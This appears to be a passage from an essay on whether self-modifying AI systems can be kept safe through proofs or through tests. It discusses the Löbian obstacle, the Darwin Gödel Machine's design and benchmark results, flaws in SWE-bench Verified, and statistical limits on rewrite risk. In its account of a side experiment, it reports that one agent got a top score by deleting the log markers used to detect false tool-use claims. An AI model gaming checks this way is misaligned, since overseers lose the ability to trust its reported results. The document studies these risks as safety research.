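No row leads to an overflow, so the tank will never overflow. Checking three groups is enough to cover an unlimited number of steps. The argument doesn't need the soundness schema, because it depends on what the controller does and not on what the controller can prove.

Fallenstein replied that designers can't verify a long chain of AIs this way. The 999,999th AI will build the millionth using design principles that no human understands. The designers can argue only in general terms that each AI builds safe successors because its own builder made sure of it. Steinhardt had also suggested that every rewrite should come with a proof that it is safe. Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI's work starts from this same rule, which leads to the Löbian obstacle.

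Steinhardt also argued that people predict their own behaviour fairly well without formal proofs. Fallenstein asked him to imagine a computer emulation of his brain that considers billions of small changes to itself. Fallenstein thought that if the emulation used ordinary careful reasoning, it would either end up broken or with different values, or reject most of the changes because it couldn't be confident enough in them. To keep the total risk from a billion changes to about 1%, each could have only a 1 in 100 billion chance of failure. Steinhardt expected that some form of reasoning closer to human thought than to formal proof would be safe enough, but he didn't describe one.

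The figure of 1 in 100 billion applies only if nobody ever repairs a failure. If the emulation kept copies of its earlier versions and could recognise a bad change within a day, it could revert to an earlier version and so tolerate a much higher failure rate. This works for changes that make it slow or confused, but less well for a change in its values, because the new version would judge itself by the new values and see nothing to repair.

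### Keeping the upper level fixed

A designer can also limit what the system may change. In the two-level design from *AI reflection problem*, a fixed outer program replaces only the inner program that acts on the world. The inner program starts out doing nothing, and the outer program stops searching only if it proves that the current inner program is the best possible.

If the outer program uses T₁ (PA plus its soundness schema) and every inner program acts on proofs in PA, the outer program can rely on the proofs of any inner program it installs. The theories don't get weaker with each replacement. After 1,000 replacements, the outer program still uses T₁ and the newest inner program still uses PA.

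The drawback is that the outer program can never adopt a faster proof search or a new axiom. It could still install an inner program that modifies itself, but the inner program then faces the Löbian obstacle. If it acts only on proofs in PA, it can't approve a successor of the same kind, whether it rewrites itself or builds a separate robot.

The inner program could send the robot's design to the outer program, which can trust a robot that uses PA. But the inner program can't prove in PA that the outer program's verdict is correct, because the verdict relies on a stronger theory, so the designers would have to make the inner program follow the verdict as a fixed rule. They would also have to define what counts as building an agent. Building a robot with its own proof checker clearly counts, but it is less clear whether writing a script, training a neural network or leaving instructions for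 a contractor does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found no sharp boundary between an agent and the world. And if the designers don't understand how the inner program works, they can't rule out that it will make its own plans for self-improvement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that keeps its upper level fixed but uses tests instead of proofs. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new tool for running tests might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

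The system improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. The language model never changes. What changes is the Python code around it, which provides the model's tools and organises its work. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round of the search on SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems from real Python projects, goes as follows:

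1. The fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts another 50, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
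4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive therefore accepts agents that score lower than their parents, whereas Schmidhuber's machine rewrites itself only if doing so raises expected utility. The best agent's line of descent includes two drops in score. A rule that required every rewrite to improve the score would have ended that line at the first drop.

A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, and tested the best agents under conditions that the search had not used.

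| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench with a different language model, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
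| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on 50 tasks but 30.7% on the full set, while the first agent's score hardly changed. Choosing the highest scorer on those 50 tasks partly selects for luck, so designers should retest the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

The last four rows show results from tests of a mild version of the change of context that worried Yudkowsky. The improvements carry over, but not always in full. The agent developed on Polyglot gained only 4.5 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent developed on SWE-bench itself.

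Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed. In one version, the first agent wrote every modification, so the system never used its better agents to make further improvements. Scores rose early and then levelled off. Another version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so a single bad change made later progress harder. Both did worse than the full system. The second result supports Steinhardt's emphasis on robustness, since the archive lets the search recover from a bad change, though only if the tests detect the fault.

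Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour, though they warn that selecting for benchmark scores could amplify faults the benchmark doesn't measure. In a side experiment, they used the system to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. The scoring program relied on markers in the logs to detect these claims. One agent got a top score by removing the markers instead of solving the problem.

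Zhang and colleagues' main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has since lost much of its standing. People had screened its tasks to ensure that all of them were solvable. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and in February 2026 it said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rated it "Flawed". The first agent and the best one faced the same faulty tests, so the rise from 20% to 50% is still some evidence of improvement. But a system that selected its successors on such tasks for long enough could come to favour agents that satisfy the faulty tests over agents that write correct code.

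### Later systems and stricter tests

Several later systems can change more of themselves, or change themselves at more times. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent modifies its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on software problems. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to make modifications.

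Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a safeguard: a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest, and that no agent can modify. If a system can edit its own tests, its designers have to trust that the earlier tests selected a version that will keep testing properly. A1 faced the same question of trust about A0, but with a proof instead of a test result.

A bad rewrite can pass any test by luck, but designers can limit the total risk by requiring stronger evidence for each successive rewrite. If the chance of wrongly passing is at most 2.5% for the first rewrite, 1.25% for the second, and half as much again for each one after that, the total risk never exceeds 5%, however many rewrites there are. This rule would suit Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machines, which require a statistical certificate for every rewrite.

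The extra testing is practical if the designers only want to know whether the average score has improved. Suppose the old and new versions attempt the same randomly chosen tasks, and the system accepts the new version if it solves at least 10 percentage points more of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a measured average can be from the true one, then requires about 740 tasks for the first rewrite, 1,990 for the tenth and 3,370 for the twentieth. So the argument that errors compound doesn't rule out testing for ordinary improvements.

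The argument is much stronger for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a new version fails disastrously on fewer than one task in a million, the designers would need to test it on about 3 million tasks without a disaster. If they halved the permitted rate with each rewrite, the twentieth rewrite would need about 1.6 trillion. Both calculations assume that the test tasks are a fair sample of what the system will face afterwards, an assumption Yudkowsky rejected.

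### Evidence that would favour each side

The case for testing would be stronger if self-modifying systems kept good properties that nobody had selected for. Researchers could check this by choosing a property, such as editing only permitted files, leaving it out of the tests that decide which agents survive, and measuring it after hundreds of rewrites. To test Yudkowsky's worry about context, they could switch to a much more capable language model partway through. The published scores of the Darwin Gödel Machine measure only coding ability.

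It would also help to know whether later rewrites are safer than earlier ones. If the chance of a critical failure starts at 1% and halves with each rewrite, because later versions are better at checking their work, the total risk stays below 2%. If the chance stays at 1% per rewrite, a critical failure is almost certain after enough rewrites. Reliable tools for reading an AI's goals would support Amodei's view that transparency matters most, and make designers less dependent on proofs and behavioural tests.

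Yudkowsky's case for proof would be stronger if a series of rewrites passed every test and then produced a system that pursued a different goal once it became more capable, especially if more testing beforehand could not have revealed the difference. But this would show only that testing is not enough. Supporters of proof also need an example of a builder that proves something useful about a successor that learns and acts in the world. Milawa's proofs are about proof checkers, whose correct results can be defined exactly. For a successor built around a language model, designers would first have to work out what theorem to prove.
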